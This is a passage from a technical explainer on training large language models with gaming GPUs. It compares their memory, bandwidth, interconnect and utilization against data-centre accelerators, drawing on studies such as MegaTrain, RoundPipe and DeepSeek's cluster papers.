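The RTX 5060 Ti is a mid-range gaming card, and without special measures its 16 GB is too little to train even a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Schultheis and Alistarh reached 7 billion parameters by adding memory savings in steps. They recomputed whole layers instead of storing their activations, halved the optimizer's running averages to 16 bits and moved them to host memory, then moved the weights and the few activations they had kept. They also split the largest remaining calculations, such as scoring every possible next token, into chunks. This freed enough room for a larger micro-batch, which does more arithmetic per transfer,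 so moving the gradients out as well became practical. The card then held only two layers at a time, one in use and one in transit. They estimated that this needs about 54 GB of host memory, near the limit of a high-end gaming PC.

The card lost very little speed to this traffic. A program that repeats almost the whole forward pass can't get much above 75 percent MFU, because a quarter of its arithmetic is repetition. The 5060 Ti exceeded that limit, at 79 percent in BF16, only because it runs faster than its specification. It reached 108 percent of its rated peak in a single large multiplication. Measured against that higher rate, its MFU was about 73 percent, close to the limit, so the card was computing nearly all the time.

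A high MFU is easier to reach on a slower chip. The RTX 5060 Ti has about a third of the 4090's peak FLOP/s but the same PCIe bandwidth, so each transfer has about three times as long to finish before the card has to wait. Schultheis and Alistarh say this is why the 5060 Ti has better utilization on large models. The 4090 still trained the 7-billion-parameter model three times as fast.

The comparison with the L40S also needs care. On the 32-billion-parameter model, four of these server cards had an FP8 MFU of 29 percent, against 51 percent for four RTX 4090s. Schultheis and Alistarh attribute this to power or heat limits. When they ran one very large matrix multiplication, an L40S reached 270 TFLOP/s, three-quarters of its advertised 362, while an RTX 4090 reached 103 percent of its advertised peak. If BF16 utilization on the 32-billion-parameter model were calculated from these measured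 rates instead of the advertised peaks, it would rise from 40 to about 54 percent for the L40S and fall from 65 to about 63 percent for the 4090.

So their explanation accounts for more than half of the gap. The rest may have the same cause as the 5060 Ti's advantage. The L40S has more than twice the 4090's peak FLOP/s but the same type of memory and link, so it spends a larger share of its time on operations that wait for data.

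These results show that a gaming card can train a model many times too large for its memory, but full pretraining could take years. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 140 billion tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model. At 1,400 tokens per second, one RTX 5060 Ti would take more than three years. Four RTX 4090s would take about six years to train the 32-billion-parameter model on 640 billion tokens. Schultheis and Alistarh's complete pretraining runs used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and at most 30 billion tokens, and they only adapted existing larger models to math problems.

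### MegaTrain: the whole model in host memory

*MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, April 2026) took offloading further by keeping every weight, gradient and running average in host memory and using the GPU as temporary workspace. In the forward pass, the program sends one layer's weights to the card, runs the layer, and discards them while the next layer's weights arrive in a second buffer. It saves activations only every few layers. The backward pass goes through the blocks of layers between these saved points in reverse order, recomputes each block's activations, and sends each layer's gradients to the host as soon as they are ready. The host's processor updates the weights, because the update involves little arithmetic and doing it on the card would require moving all the averages across PCIe and back.

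This can work because the arithmetic for a large batch takes longer than sending the parameters. A layer with *P* parameters occupies 2 × *P* bytes in 16-bit numbers and needs 2 × *P* FLOP per token to run forward. *P* cancels out, so the arithmetic takes longer whenever the batch has more tokens than the card's FLOP/s divided by the link's bytes per second. An RTX 3090 on the older PCIe 3.0, at 16 GB/s, needs about 4,450 tokens. An H200 on PCIe 4.0 needs about 31,000 because it finishes its arithmetic sooner. In Yuan and colleagues' test, the RTX 3090 processed 24,576 tokens at a time with a 14-billion-parameter model, well above its minimum.

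Tests of the program covered five kinds of GPU, four of which appear in the table below. The GH200 connects an H100-class GPU to a CPU and 480 GB of host memory over a link about seven times faster than PCIe.

| GPU | Parameters | Measured TFLOP/s | Share of BF16 training peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GH200, 96 GB | 7 billion | 284 | 29% |
| A100, 80 GB | 7 billion | 128 | 41% |
| A100, 80 GB | 32 billion | 114 | 37% |
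| RTX A6000 workstation card, 48 GB | 14 billion | 57 | 37% |
| RTX 3090, 24 GB | 7 billion | 35 | 49% |
| RTX 3090, 24 GB | 14 billion | 30 | 42% |

Measured against the 71.2 TFLOP/s available for BF16 training, the RTX 3090 came closer to its peak than any other card in the table, although the tests used different host computers and batch sizes. Yuan and colleagues list its peak as 142 TFLOP/s, which would put its share near 25 percent, but that is the rate with 16-bit accumulation. Without the second buffer, which lets transfers overlap with arithmetic, speed in one test fell from 266 to 183 TFLOP/s.

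The largest model had 120 billion parameters and ran on a single H200 with 1.5 TB of host memory. At Yuan and colleagues' count of 12 bytes per parameter, it needs 1,440 GB, so model size is limited by host memory rather than the card's own memory. It is also a mixture of experts, in which each token uses only a fraction of the parameters, so it takes much less arithmetic than an ordinary model of its size.

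MegaTrain runs on one GPU at a time and is meant for adapting finished models, where a few million tokens can be enough. The RTX 3090 processed 341 tokens per second with the 14-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 10 million tokens would take about 8 hours, and the 280 billion needed for full training would take about 26 years. Some of the reported numbers are also hard to reconcile. The 14-billion-parameter run on the RTX 3090 used 104 GB of host memory, or about 7 bytes per parameter instead of 12. For a test that saved activations at every layer, the paper reports a speed of 184 TFLOP/s in the text but 240 in the table.

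### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

The comparison of FLOP/s with bytes per second also applies to a card's own memory. Every operation on a GPU does a certain amount of arithmetic for each byte it moves between memory and the arithmetic units, and this ratio is its arithmetic intensity. The roofline model uses it to predict the highest speed an operation can reach:

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

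On a graph, the limit rises with intensity until it reaches the peak, then stays flat. It reaches the peak at an intensity equal to the peak divided by the bandwidth. An operation below that intensity leaves arithmetic units idle while they wait for data, so a higher peak wouldn't speed it up.

| Chip | BF16 peak (TFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | FLOP per byte needed to stay busy |
|---|---|---|---|
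| H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 37 |
| RTX 5090 | 209.5 | 1.8 | 116 |
| A100 | 312 | 2.0 | 156 |
| RTX 4090 | 165.2 | 1.0 | 165 |
| H200 | 989.5 | 4.8 | 206 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 503.8 | 1.8 | 280 |
| H100 | 989.4 | 3.35 | 295 |
| DGX Spark | about 125 | 0.27 | about 460 |

The gaming cards need less arithmetic per byte than the H100 or H200. Their arithmetic is slower by a larger factor than their memory is, partly because NVIDIA halves their training rate. Without that halving, the RTX 5090 would need 233 FLOP per byte.

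Large matrix multiplications have intensities well above every threshold in the table. Multiplying two square matrices with *n* rows takes 2 × *n*³ FLOP, while reading both and writing the result moves 6 × *n*² bytes in BF16, so the intensity is *n* / 3 FLOP per byte. More typically, a layer might apply a 4,096 by 16,384 weight matrix to 8,192 tokens, which takes 1.1 trillion FLOP and moves 470 million bytes, or about 2,300 FLOP per byte. Real programs move more than this minimum because the matrices don't fit in the cache, but the intensity is far enough above the thresholds to allow for that.

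The margin shrinks in small models and in FP8. Luo and colleagues found that FP8 multiplications reach the memory-bandwidth limit sooner than BF16 ones, because the arithmetic finishes faster and the conversions add traffic. A larger micro-batch raises the arithmetic intensity but takes up more memory. They measured each type of multiplication in their model, looked for the smallest micro-batch at which speed stopped rising, and settled on two passages of 4,096 tokens. A card with little memory may not have room for a micro-batch large enough to keep bandwidth from limiting its speed.

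The lighter operations run far below peak FLOP/s. Normalization does roughly one FLOP per byte, so an H100 can reach only 3.35 TFLOP/s, a third of a percent of its peak, and an RTX 5090 about 1.8 TFLOP/s, just under one percent. The weight update does even fewer FLOPs per byte. For each parameter, it reads and writes about 28 bytes and performs about a dozen operations. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore moves 196 GB per update, which takes 59 milliseconds at an H100's bandwidth and 109 at an RTX 5090's.

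Yet 59 milliseconds is small compared with the 22 seconds an H100 needs, at peak speed, for the rest of a 500,000-token step. The intermediate operations within each layer take longer in total, but their share of the time shrinks as models grow, because the arithmetic in a matrix multiplication grows faster than the data it handles. Schultheis and Alistarh saw this shift when they switched to FP8, which speeds up only the multiplications. On one RTX 4090, it made training 20 percent faster at 0.5 billion parameters and 59 percent faster at 7 billion. So memory bandwidth isn't why gaming cards fall behind accelerators of equal peak FLOP/s in training large models.

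### The DGX Spark: a large, slow memory

NVIDIA's DGX Spark has 128 GB of memory, more than an H100, but can read only about 300 GB/s. The RTX 5060 Ti has just 16 GB but reads it faster, at 448 GB/s.

A model with 0.5 billion parameters fits easily on both the Spark and the gaming card, so capacity makes no difference. In FP8 the Spark trained it at 17,000 tokens per second and the gaming card at 16,500, although the Spark has about twice the peak FLOP/s. Switching to FP8 did not speed up training on the Spark, because its slow memory slowed the lighter operations and FP8 gave it more data to move.

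At 7 billion parameters, the 5060 Ti has to recompute every layer and send most of its data over PCIe, while the Spark needs no offloading. At that size, the Spark was 1.7 times as fast in FP8 and 1.9 times as fast in BF16. Its BF16 utilization was 63 percent, which is close to its practical limit, since even a single large matrix multiplication reached only about 70 percent of the advertised peak, probably because of power limits. The Spark's larger memory helped once the model was too big for the 5060 Ti, whose higher bandwidth helped with smaller models.

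But the RTX 4090, with 24 GB of fast memory, beat the Spark at both sizes, by a factor of 2.3 in BF16 on the small model and 1.6 on the large one. Memory capacity mostly determines which models a machine can train without workarounds. Nine Sparks or 14 H100s could hold the 1,120 GB needed for a 70-billion-parameter model, but the Sparks would have about 8 percent of the H100s' peak FLOP/s.

### Text generation and reinforcement learning

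Memory bandwidth matters most when a model generates text. The model produces one token at a time, and the card has to read all of the weights for each one. A BF16 weight takes up 2 bytes and is used in 2 FLOP, so the intensity is 1 FLOP per byte. For a 7-billion-parameter model with 14 GB of weights, bandwidth limits a single stream of text to about 240 tokens per second on an H100, 128 on an RTX 5090 and 20 on a DGX Spark. The RTX 5090 has 21 percent of the H100's peak BF16 FLOP/s, but its limit on generation speed is 53 percent of the H100's.

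Generating many texts at once raises the arithmetic intensity, because the card reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. An H100 would need to generate about 295 texts at once to keep its arithmetic units busy, and an RTX 5090 about 116. Memory capacity then becomes the limit, because the card has to store a KV cache for each text, which holds intermediate results for all earlier tokens. The card also has to read a text's whole cache to produce that text's next token.

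In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7.6 billion parameters, the cache takes about 57 KB per token, or 0.94 GB for a text of 16,384 tokens. After loading the weights, an RTX 5090 has room for about 17 texts of that length and an H100 for about 69. Reading everything in memory once takes the RTX 5090 18 milliseconds and the H100 24, which limits them to at most 950 and 2,900 tokens per second. With long texts, the RTX 5090 therefore drops to about a third of the H100's speed. That is still faster relative to the H100 than its peak FLOP/s would imply, and a group of RTX 5090s with the same total peak as one H100 would generate about one and a half times as fast.

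Memory bandwidth matters for reinforcement learning, the method developers use to train models to reason. The model writes many answers to each problem, a program scores them, and the training step makes the better answers more likely. These answers, called rollouts, have to be fresh because the model changes with every update. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites measurements in which writing them takes roughly 70 percent, 85 percent or more than 90 percent of the time in each step, with the highest shares for long outputs. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports 65 to 72 percent. With a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, writing one round of answers typically takes 15 to 20 minutes, and *SortedRL* (2026) identifies memory bandwidth as the main limit on speed.

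*AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared the cost per token of the H20, which has high memory bandwidth but low peak FLOP/s, with that of the H800, an earlier version of the H100 for China that keeps the H100's much higher peak. At rental prices of $1.85 per hour for the H20 and $5.28 for the H800, the H20 was about 2.7 times cheaper for generating text, and the H800 was about 3.1 times cheaper for the training step. Only these ratios are usable, because the listed costs are too high to apply to single tokens.

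Adjusted for rental prices, these ratios mean that one H20 generated text about 95 percent as fast as one H800, with 15 percent of its peak FLOP/s. In the training step, the H800 was almost nine times as fast as the H20, although its peak is only 6.7 times as high. Yan and colleagues then gave each chip the work it did better for its price. A mixed group of 24 H800s and 24 H20s finished reinforcement learning steps at least 1.49 times as fast as either 32 H800s or 88 H20s, which cost about the same as the mixed group.

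They didn't test gaming cards, but the RTX 5090 falls between the H20 and the H800 in FLOP per byte on the roofline, so it should also do relatively better at generating than at training. Their system lets separate groups of chips generate and train at the same time, so someone with both gaming and data-center cards could use the gaming cards for generation. Peak FLOP/s would understate their contribution to such a run.

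Better software can narrow this advantage by making generation depend less on bandwidth, for example by generating more answers at once. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent quadrupled the number of answers per update in one setup, and collecting them took only 1.74 times as long. In a second setup, generation speed rose by 31 percent when they doubled the number and by only 36 percent when they quadrupled it. The time for the weight update doubled when the batch doubled, as expected for work limited by arithmetic.

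Another approach, speculative decoding, uses a quick method to guess several tokens ahead and has the main model check them together, so the GPU does more arithmetic each time it reads the weights. In tests reported in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, it made generation 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast and whole reinforcement learning steps about 1.4 times as fast. But the guesses often come from a second, smaller model, which also needs memory. *NgramRL* (2026) describes GPU memory in reinforcement learning as already full of weights, optimizer averages, gradients and the KV cache. A 32 GB card has less room for a second model than an 80 GB one.

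The estimates for the RTX 5090 also assume that the model fits on one card. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take 140 GB in BF16, so they need at least five RTX 5090s or two H100s, and the cards must exchange data for every token they generate.

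## Links between chips: NVLink, PCIe and the network

An RTX 5090 exchanges data with other cards over PCIe at up to 64 GB/s in each direction, while an H100 can use NVLink at up to 450 GB/s. The delay from the slower link depends mainly on how the program divides the work, because data, pipeline and tensor parallelism send very different amounts of data between cards.

| Method | What the cards send | How often | Overlap with arithmetic |
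|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradients for all the parameters a card holds | Once per step | Possible during the last backward pass of the step |
| Pipeline parallelism | Activations where one card's layers end and the next card's begin, and gradients on the way back | Twice per micro-batch at each boundary | Easy, because the card can work on another micro-batch |
| Tensor parallelism | Partial results for every token | Four times per layer for each micro-batch | Limited, because the next calculation needs the result |

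Lamy-Poirier (2021) concluded in *Layered gradient accumulation and modular pipeline parallelism* that tensor parallelism is generally feasible only with the fastest links, such as NVLink. Developers with data-center accelerators therefore tend to use tensor parallelism within a server and data and pipeline parallelism between servers.

### How long an all-reduce takes

Data and tensor parallelism both rely on all-reduce, an operation in which each card starts with its own list of numbers and ends with the sum of all the lists. In data parallelism, the lists are gradients.

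A common way to do this is to arrange the *k* cards in a ring and cut each list into *k* pieces. In each round, every card passes one piece to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers to it. After *k* − 1 rounds, each card holds one finished piece of the total. Another *k* − 1 rounds pass the finished pieces around the ring. Each round sends 1/*k* of the list, so:

all-reduce time = 2 × (*k* − 1) / *k* × message size / bandwidth

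Each card sends 1.75 times the size of the list when there are eight cards, and almost twice its size when there are hundreds. With hundreds of cards, the earlier 7-billion-parameter example, which has 14 GB of gradients, would therefore require each card to send close to 28 GB, about twice the rough estimate given there.

The formula should use measured bandwidth. NVIDIA's test program for these operations times an all-reduce, divides the message size by the time, and multiplies by the same factor of 2 × (*k* − 1) / *k*. The result is called bus bandwidth and is meant to be compared with the speed of the physical link, according to *What is the busBW in nccl-tests?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum.

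### Measured link speeds

NVIDIA's software blocks gaming cards from sending data directly to one another over PCIe, so the data goes first to the computer's main memory and then to the second card. Luo and colleagues measured the links in their RTX 5090 cluster with and without direct transfer.

| Measurement | Direct transfer off | Direct transfer on |
|---|---|---|
| One card to another, one direction | 31.5 GB/s | 56 GB/s |
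| Between two cards, both directions combined | 32 GB/s | 111 GB/s |
| Latency (delay before data arrives) | 14.3 microseconds | 0.4 microseconds |
| All-reduce, four cards attached to one CPU | 16.33 GB/s | 46.31 GB/s |
| All-reduce, eight cards in one server | 14.75 GB/s | 27.34 GB/s |
| All-reduce, 24 cards in three servers | 8.87 GB/s | 19.93 GB/s |

The last row shows a test of direct transfer between a card and its server's network adapter, which NVIDIA's software also blocks. Both blocks are in software, so the cards can perform better than their standard settings allow. The PCIe limit of 64 GB/s each way is physical, so software changes can't raise it.

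Two cards with direct transfer enabled come close to that ceiling, but eight cards reach less than half of it. *Understanding Multi-GPU Topologies Within a Single Host* (2026) gives the general reason, which is that PCIe traffic passes through shared components and the CPU, and an operation involving every card has to wait for the slowest path. Luo and colleagues' servers have two CPUs with four cards each, so an eight-card all-reduce also has to cross from one CPU to the other. A four-card all-reduce avoids that crossing and is 1.7 times as fast.

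Other PCIe servers may be even slower. A chapter in a Manning programming book gives 8 to 12 GB/s for an all-reduce in a server that has only PCIe. Luo and colleagues warn that on some CPUs, heavy direct traffic among many cards can cause congestion, and transfers through main memory can then be faster.

*How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026), a commentary on a chapter of the online textbook *How to Scale Your Model*, gives an all-reduce speed for H100s of about 370 GB/s with large messages and about 150 GB/s with messages of around 58 MB. *Where tensor-parallel inference hits the NVLink wall* (2026) reports a similar large-message speed, 366 GB/s, from tests on four H100s in an eight-GPU server. Manning's chapter gives about 475 GB/s for eight GPUs, which is more than NVLink carries in one direction. Bus bandwidth can exceed that limit because it is a calculated figure, and NVLink's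 switches can do some of the adding, so the cards send less data than the formula assumes.

The H100's all-reduce runs at 370 GB/s, 13.5 times as fast as the RTX 5090's with direct transfer on. The H100 also does 4.7 times as much arithmetic per second, so it has more data to exchange in the same time. Per unit of peak BF16 arithmetic, its all-reduce is only 2.9 times as fast, or 5.3 times with the RTX 5090's direct transfer off. The datasheet link speeds of 900 and 128 GB/s give a ratio of just 1.5. Most of the RTX 5090's disadvantage per FLOP/s therefore comes from the indirect and shared paths its data has to take.

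Faster arithmetic has also made links a bigger problem for data-center accelerators. According to Hazy Research's *One Kernel for All Your GPUs* (2025), BF16 arithmetic became 7.2 times as fast between the A100 in 2020 and the B200 in 2024, but NVLink became only 3 times as fast and links between servers only twice as fast. The gap grew less for gaming cards, whose peak BF16 arithmetic almost tripled between the RTX 3090 and the RTX 5090, while the move from PCIe 4.0 to PCIe 5.0 doubled their link speed.

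The network between servers depends less on the type of GPU, because the owner chooses the network equipment. The RTX 5090 servers used by Luo and colleagues each have one InfiniBand connection of 400 gigabits per second, or 50 GB/s each way, for eight cards. NVIDIA's reference design for H100 clusters uses InfiniBand of the same speed, but large clusters often give every accelerator its own connection. An eight-H100 server built that way has eight times the network bandwidth of one of the RTX 5090 servers and 4.7 times the peak arithmetic. At equal peak FLOP/s, it therefore has 1.7 times the network bandwidth, and someone building a gaming-card cluster could narrow that gap by buying more network adapters.

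### Data parallelism with a 2-billion-parameter model

The gradients of a 2-billion-parameter model take up 4 GB in 16-bit numbers. Combining the gradients across eight RTX 5090s at 27.34 GB/s takes 1.75 × 4 / 27.34 = 0.26 seconds. Eight H100s at 370 GB/s take 0.019 seconds.

The GPUs exchange gradients once per step, however many tokens the step uses. With the Puro-2B run's 6.3 million tokens per step, the arithmetic takes 45 seconds on eight RTX 5090s at their BF16 peak and 9.5 seconds on eight H100s. The exchange adds less than 1 percent to either time. Even with direct transfer off, it would add only 0.47 seconds to the RTX 5090s' step. Sending gradients as 32-bit numbers, as some programs do, would double these exchange times, but they would still be a small part of each step.

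Exchanging gradients takes a larger share of each training step as cards are added, as in the earlier RTX 4090 example. The token counts and running times that Luo and colleagues report imply about 13 seconds per step with 24 cards and 4 seconds with 96. At the 24-card rate of 19.93 GB/s, combining the whole model's gradients would take 0.39 seconds, or 3 percent of the step. If 96 cards reached the same rate, the exchange would take about 0.40 seconds, or 10 percent of their shorter step. Without direct transfer to the network adapter, that share would be 22 percent.

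These are estimates, because Luo and colleagues also split the model between pipeline stages. Each card then has fewer gradients to send, but several exchanges share a server's network connection at once, so the total traffic is about the same. They report that gradient exchange took a larger fraction of each step on 96 cards.

A card can send one layer's gradients while computing the next layer's, but only part of the exchange overlaps with computation if the card splits its tokens into many micro-batches, because the gradients are complete only in the last one. On 24 cards, each copy of the Puro-2B model processed 64 micro-batches per step, at about 0.2 seconds each. The backward pass takes about two-thirds of that time, or 0.13 seconds, so at most a third of a 0.39-second exchange could overlap with it.

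To get around this limit, Lamy-Poirier proposed running all the micro-batches through one layer before starting the next. Each layer's gradients are then complete much earlier, so the exchange can spread over the whole backward pass. He calculated that combining this method with a similar change to pipeline parallelism would reduce the demands on the network enough to make a fast InfiniBand connection unnecessary.

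### Tensor parallelism with a 70-billion-parameter model

In tensor parallelism, every card processes the same tokens with its own slice of each weight matrix. The cards must then add up their partial results, an operation called an all-reduce, before the next part of the layer can begin. A standard transformer layer requires two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

Eight RTX 5090s spend longer exchanging data than computing when they train a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and a hidden size of 8,192 on one passage of 4,096 tokens. Each all-reduce adds up results that take 4,096 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or 67 MB, so it lasts 1.75 × 67 MB / 27.34 GB/s = 4.3 milliseconds. The four all-reduces in each layer take 17 milliseconds. Each layer has 875 million parameters, so by the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, its arithmetic takes 13 milliseconds with all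 eight cards running at peak.

| | RTX 5090s, direct transfer off | RTX 5090s, direct transfer on | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-reduce speed, eight cards (GB/s) | 14.75 | 27.34 | 150 to 370 |
| Traffic per layer (ms) | 32 | 17 | 3.1 to 1.3 |
| Arithmetic per layer at peak (ms) | 13 | 13 | 2.7 |
| Share of time spent on traffic without overlap | 71% | 57% | 54% to 32% |

The H100 column has a range because each message is 67 MB, and *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* puts the speed at only 150 GB/s for messages close to that size. At that speed, eight H100s would also spend more time on traffic than on arithmetic. Real cards compute more slowly than their peak, so arithmetic takes longer and traffic takes a smaller share of the time in every column.

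But eight H100s have 4.7 times the combined peak of eight RTX 5090s, so an equal-peak comparison should use 1.7 H100s. Two H100s would need 11 milliseconds for the layer's arithmetic and, if they reached the same all-reduce speeds, 0.7 to 1.8 milliseconds for its traffic. Traffic would take 6 to 14 percent of their time, compared with 57 percent on the RTX 5090s. The RTX 5090s are at a disadvantage partly because their links are slow and partly because the same work has to be split among more cards.

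A larger batch doesn't solve this problem, because traffic and arithmetic both grow in proportion to the number of tokens. A wider model helps, because arithmetic grows with the square of the hidden size and traffic only in proportion to it. For a small model with a hidden size of 2,048, which is typical at about 2 billion parameters, traffic on eight RTX 5090s would take nearly six times as long as arithmetic. FP8 also makes the ratio worse if the program still sends results in 16 bits, because it speeds up only the arithmetic.

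Splitting each layer among the four cards attached to one CPU would work better. At 46.31 GB/s, the 70-billion-parameter model's traffic would take 8.7 milliseconds per layer and the arithmetic would take 26 milliseconds, so traffic would take a quarter of the total time. The other four cards could process a different passage. However, this layout depends on direct transfer, and each card would have to hold twice as much of the model.

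*Flux* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2024) compares training on two clusters of 128 A100s, one with NVLink inside each server and the other with PCIe. Each cluster trained models with 70 and 175 billion parameters, using eight-way tensor parallelism. Tensor-parallel communication took about 8 to 11 percent of training time with NVLink and 40 to 75 percent with PCIe, though the PCIe range also includes tests of trained models processing prompts. If the arithmetic took equally long on both clusters, the PCIe cluster needed between 1.5 and 3.6 times as long for the same work. The 57 percent calculated for RTX 5090s is near the middle of the measured PCIe range.

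Chang and colleagues then tried to hide the communication by running it during the calculation. Earlier programs did this by cutting each matrix multiplication into a few smaller ones, so that the card could send one result while it calculated the next. But GPUs are less efficient at small multiplications, and on the PCIe cluster this sometimes took longer than not overlapping. Their method, Flux, keeps the multiplication whole and sends each small block of the result as soon as it is ready. It hid about 40 percent of the communication on the PCIe cluster and 63 percent on the one with NVLink. On PCIe, training became up to 1.24 times as fast, but was still much slower than with NVLink. Part of the method requires direct transfer between cards, so it wouldn't work fully on gaming cards with NVIDIA's standard software.

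In text generation with tensor parallelism, latency matters more than bandwidth. To produce one token with the 70-billion-parameter model, the cards perform 160 all-reduces, two for each layer, of only 16 KB each. *Where tensor-parallel inference hits the NVLink wall* warns against using the 366 GB/s figure for this kind of work even on H100s. In an eight-card ring, each all-reduce takes 14 transfers, one after another. At Luo and colleagues' latency of 14.3 microseconds per transfer with direct transfer off, 160 all-reduces would take about 32 milliseconds, while reading each card's share of the weights from memory takes only 10. With direct transfer on, the transfers would take about 1 millisecond, plus software delays. The RTX 5090's high memory bandwidth is therefore worth much less in reinforcement learning if the model is too big for one card.

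### Large models without tensor parallelism

Someone training a 70-billion-parameter model on gaming cards can divide it in two other ways. One is to shard the weights. For each micro-batch, a card then has to receive the 140 GB of weights once for the forward pass and again for the backward pass, and send out 140 GB of gradients. At 19.93 GB/s, these transfers would take about 21 seconds on 96 RTX 5090s. Processing one 4,096-token passage per card takes 8 seconds at peak FLOP/s, so the transfers would take about 70 percent of the total time if none of them overlapped with computation.

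A larger micro-batch helps here, unlike in tensor parallelism, because it adds arithmetic without making the weights larger. With three passages per card, the arithmetic would take about 25 seconds, longer than the transfers take. But the saved layer inputs for three passages need 16 GB, and each card's share of the model needs another 11.7 GB. That leaves about 4 GB of a 32 GB card for everything else, so the small memory makes the slow link harder to work around.

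The other way is pipeline parallelism, which needs very little traffic. If each of eight RTX 5090s holds ten of the 80 layers, each card takes about a second to do the arithmetic for one passage. In that time, it sends 67 MB to the next card on the forward pass and 67 MB to the previous card on the backward pass, which takes 2.4 milliseconds with direct transfer on and 4.3 milliseconds with it off. Even the network between servers would be fast enough.

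Pipeline parallelism leaves cards idle for part of each step. The last card can't start until the first micro-batch has gone through all the others, and the early cards have to wait for gradients to come back. With *p* stages and *m* micro-batches, this waiting lengthens a step by a fraction of (*p* − 1) / *m*, according to Lamy-Poirier. With eight stages, a step would take 88 percent longer with 8 micro-batches and 5.5 percent longer with 128. Cards also wait when stages take unequal time. The final layer can require as much arithmetic as several ordinary layers, and the other cards have to wait for the card that has it.

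*Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline for gaming cards that reduces both kinds of waiting. The team is at Tsinghua University but is not the one that trained Puro-2B. In earlier pipeline programs, each card kept the same layers throughout training, and idle time could reach 30 percent. RoundPipe stores the model in the computer's main memory and sends each group of layers to the next card in turn.

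Because no layer belongs to a particular card, the program can use any number of stages and make them take nearly equal time. A forward stage usually contains three layers and a backward stage only one, since a backward pass with recomputation takes about three times as long as a forward pass. The program also sends weights in small pieces between the more urgent transfers of activations. Idle time fell below 4.5 percent in simulations based on measured layer times.

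The tests compared two servers with eight GPUs each. One had RTX 4090s connected by PCIe 4.0, at 32 GB/s each way. The other had A800s, a version of the A100 for China, connected by NVLink at 200 GB/s each way. On the RTX 4090s, RoundPipe trained 1.48 to 2.16 times as fast as the best existing program, for models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Its speed there was always more than 76 percent of what existing programs reached on the A800s. An RTX 4090 has only 53 percent of an A800's peak speed in 16-bit training arithmetic, so the RTX 4090s running RoundPipe reached a larger share of their peak than the A800s running existing programs.

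Some of that result comes from better software. RoundPipe also ran on the A800s, where it was up to 1.47 times as fast as the best existing program. If that largest gain coincided with the RTX 4090s' weakest result, they would have about 52 percent of the A800s' speed with the same software. Even in that worst case, their speed would be in proportion to their peak FLOP/s, although their links are less than a sixth as fast. This is possible because RoundPipe transfers data only between each GPU and main memory, so neither NVLink nor the software block on direct transfer between GPUs affects it.

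The gaming-card server was also cheaper, at $2.32 per hour compared with $8.16 for the A800 server. At 76 percent of the speed, it would process 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as the A800 server running existing programs.

RoundPipe gets part of its speed by updating the weights on the CPU while the GPUs start the next step, so the GPUs work with weights that are one update old. Luo, Gao and colleagues cite earlier work that found no harm to training from this delay. When they turned off the delayed updates, RoundPipe's speedup over existing programs on the RTX 4090s fell to between 1.15 and 1.63 times.

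The results cover only fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model, on a single server. Each speed is an average over ten steps rather than a full training run. RoundPipe also needs about 20 bytes of main memory per parameter, or more than 650 GB for the 32-billion-parameter model. Luo, Gao and colleagues describe how it could work across several servers, either through data parallelism between them or by spreading the layers over all of them, but they didn't test either method.

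### DeepSeek's clusters

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had designed a much larger system to work with slow links before these gaming-card systems appeared. Its paper *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes a cluster of about 10,000 A100s of the type that plugs into a PCIe slot. Each server had eight A100s and one 200-gigabit-per-second network connection, half as fast as the one in Luo and colleagues' RTX 5090 servers.

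DeepSeek wrote its own all-reduce program for this hardware. The cards in a server copy their gradients to main memory, where the CPU adds them up, and only the sum goes over the network. Each card therefore sends its gradients once and receives the total once, instead of sending almost twice that amount around a ring. DeepSeek measured 6.3 to 8.1 GB/s between servers with this program and 1.6 to 4.8 GB/s with NVIDIA's standard one. DeepSeek reported that the cluster came close to the performance of NVIDIA's own A100 servers at half the cost and with 40 percent less energy.

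DeepSeek's cluster shows that data and pipeline parallelism can work on thousands of cards without NVLink connecting all the GPUs in each server. But when the company turned to large language models, it found PCIe insufficient and added NVLink bridges between pairs of A100s so that it could use tensor parallelism within each pair. An RTX 5090 has no connector for such a bridge.

DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. NVIDIA had reduced this chip's NVLink speed from the H100's 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s to comply with US export rules. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which each token uses 37 billion. The parameters are divided into groups called experts, which are stored on different cards, so each token's data has to travel to the cards with the experts it needs and back. Hazy Research found that communication can take nearly half of the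 time in mixture-of-experts layers.

DeepSeek trained V3 without tensor parallelism. Its layout combined pipeline parallelism with experts spread over many cards, as *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* describes. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the company kept traffic manageable by sending each token to experts on at most four servers and by overlapping the arithmetic of one micro-batch with the communication of another. It also reserved 20 of each H800's 132 processor cores for communication, so about 15 percent of the cores did no model arithmetic while handling traffic.

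V3 is strong evidence that cutting a chip's link speed by more than half, without changing its peak FLOP/s, doesn't prevent a large training run. It is weaker evidence about gaming cards, because an H800's NVLink is still three times as fast as PCIe 5.0 on paper. Each H800 also had its own network connection of 400 gigabits per second, while eight RTX 5090s shared one such connection in the Puro-2B cluster. And an H800 has 80 GB of memory, so DeepSeek could split the model across fewer chips than 32 GB cards would have required.

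## Utilization in measured training runs

Memory limits, slow links and imperfect software all reduce the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that goes into training. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) measures their combined effect:

MFU = (tokens per second × model FLOP per token) / (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

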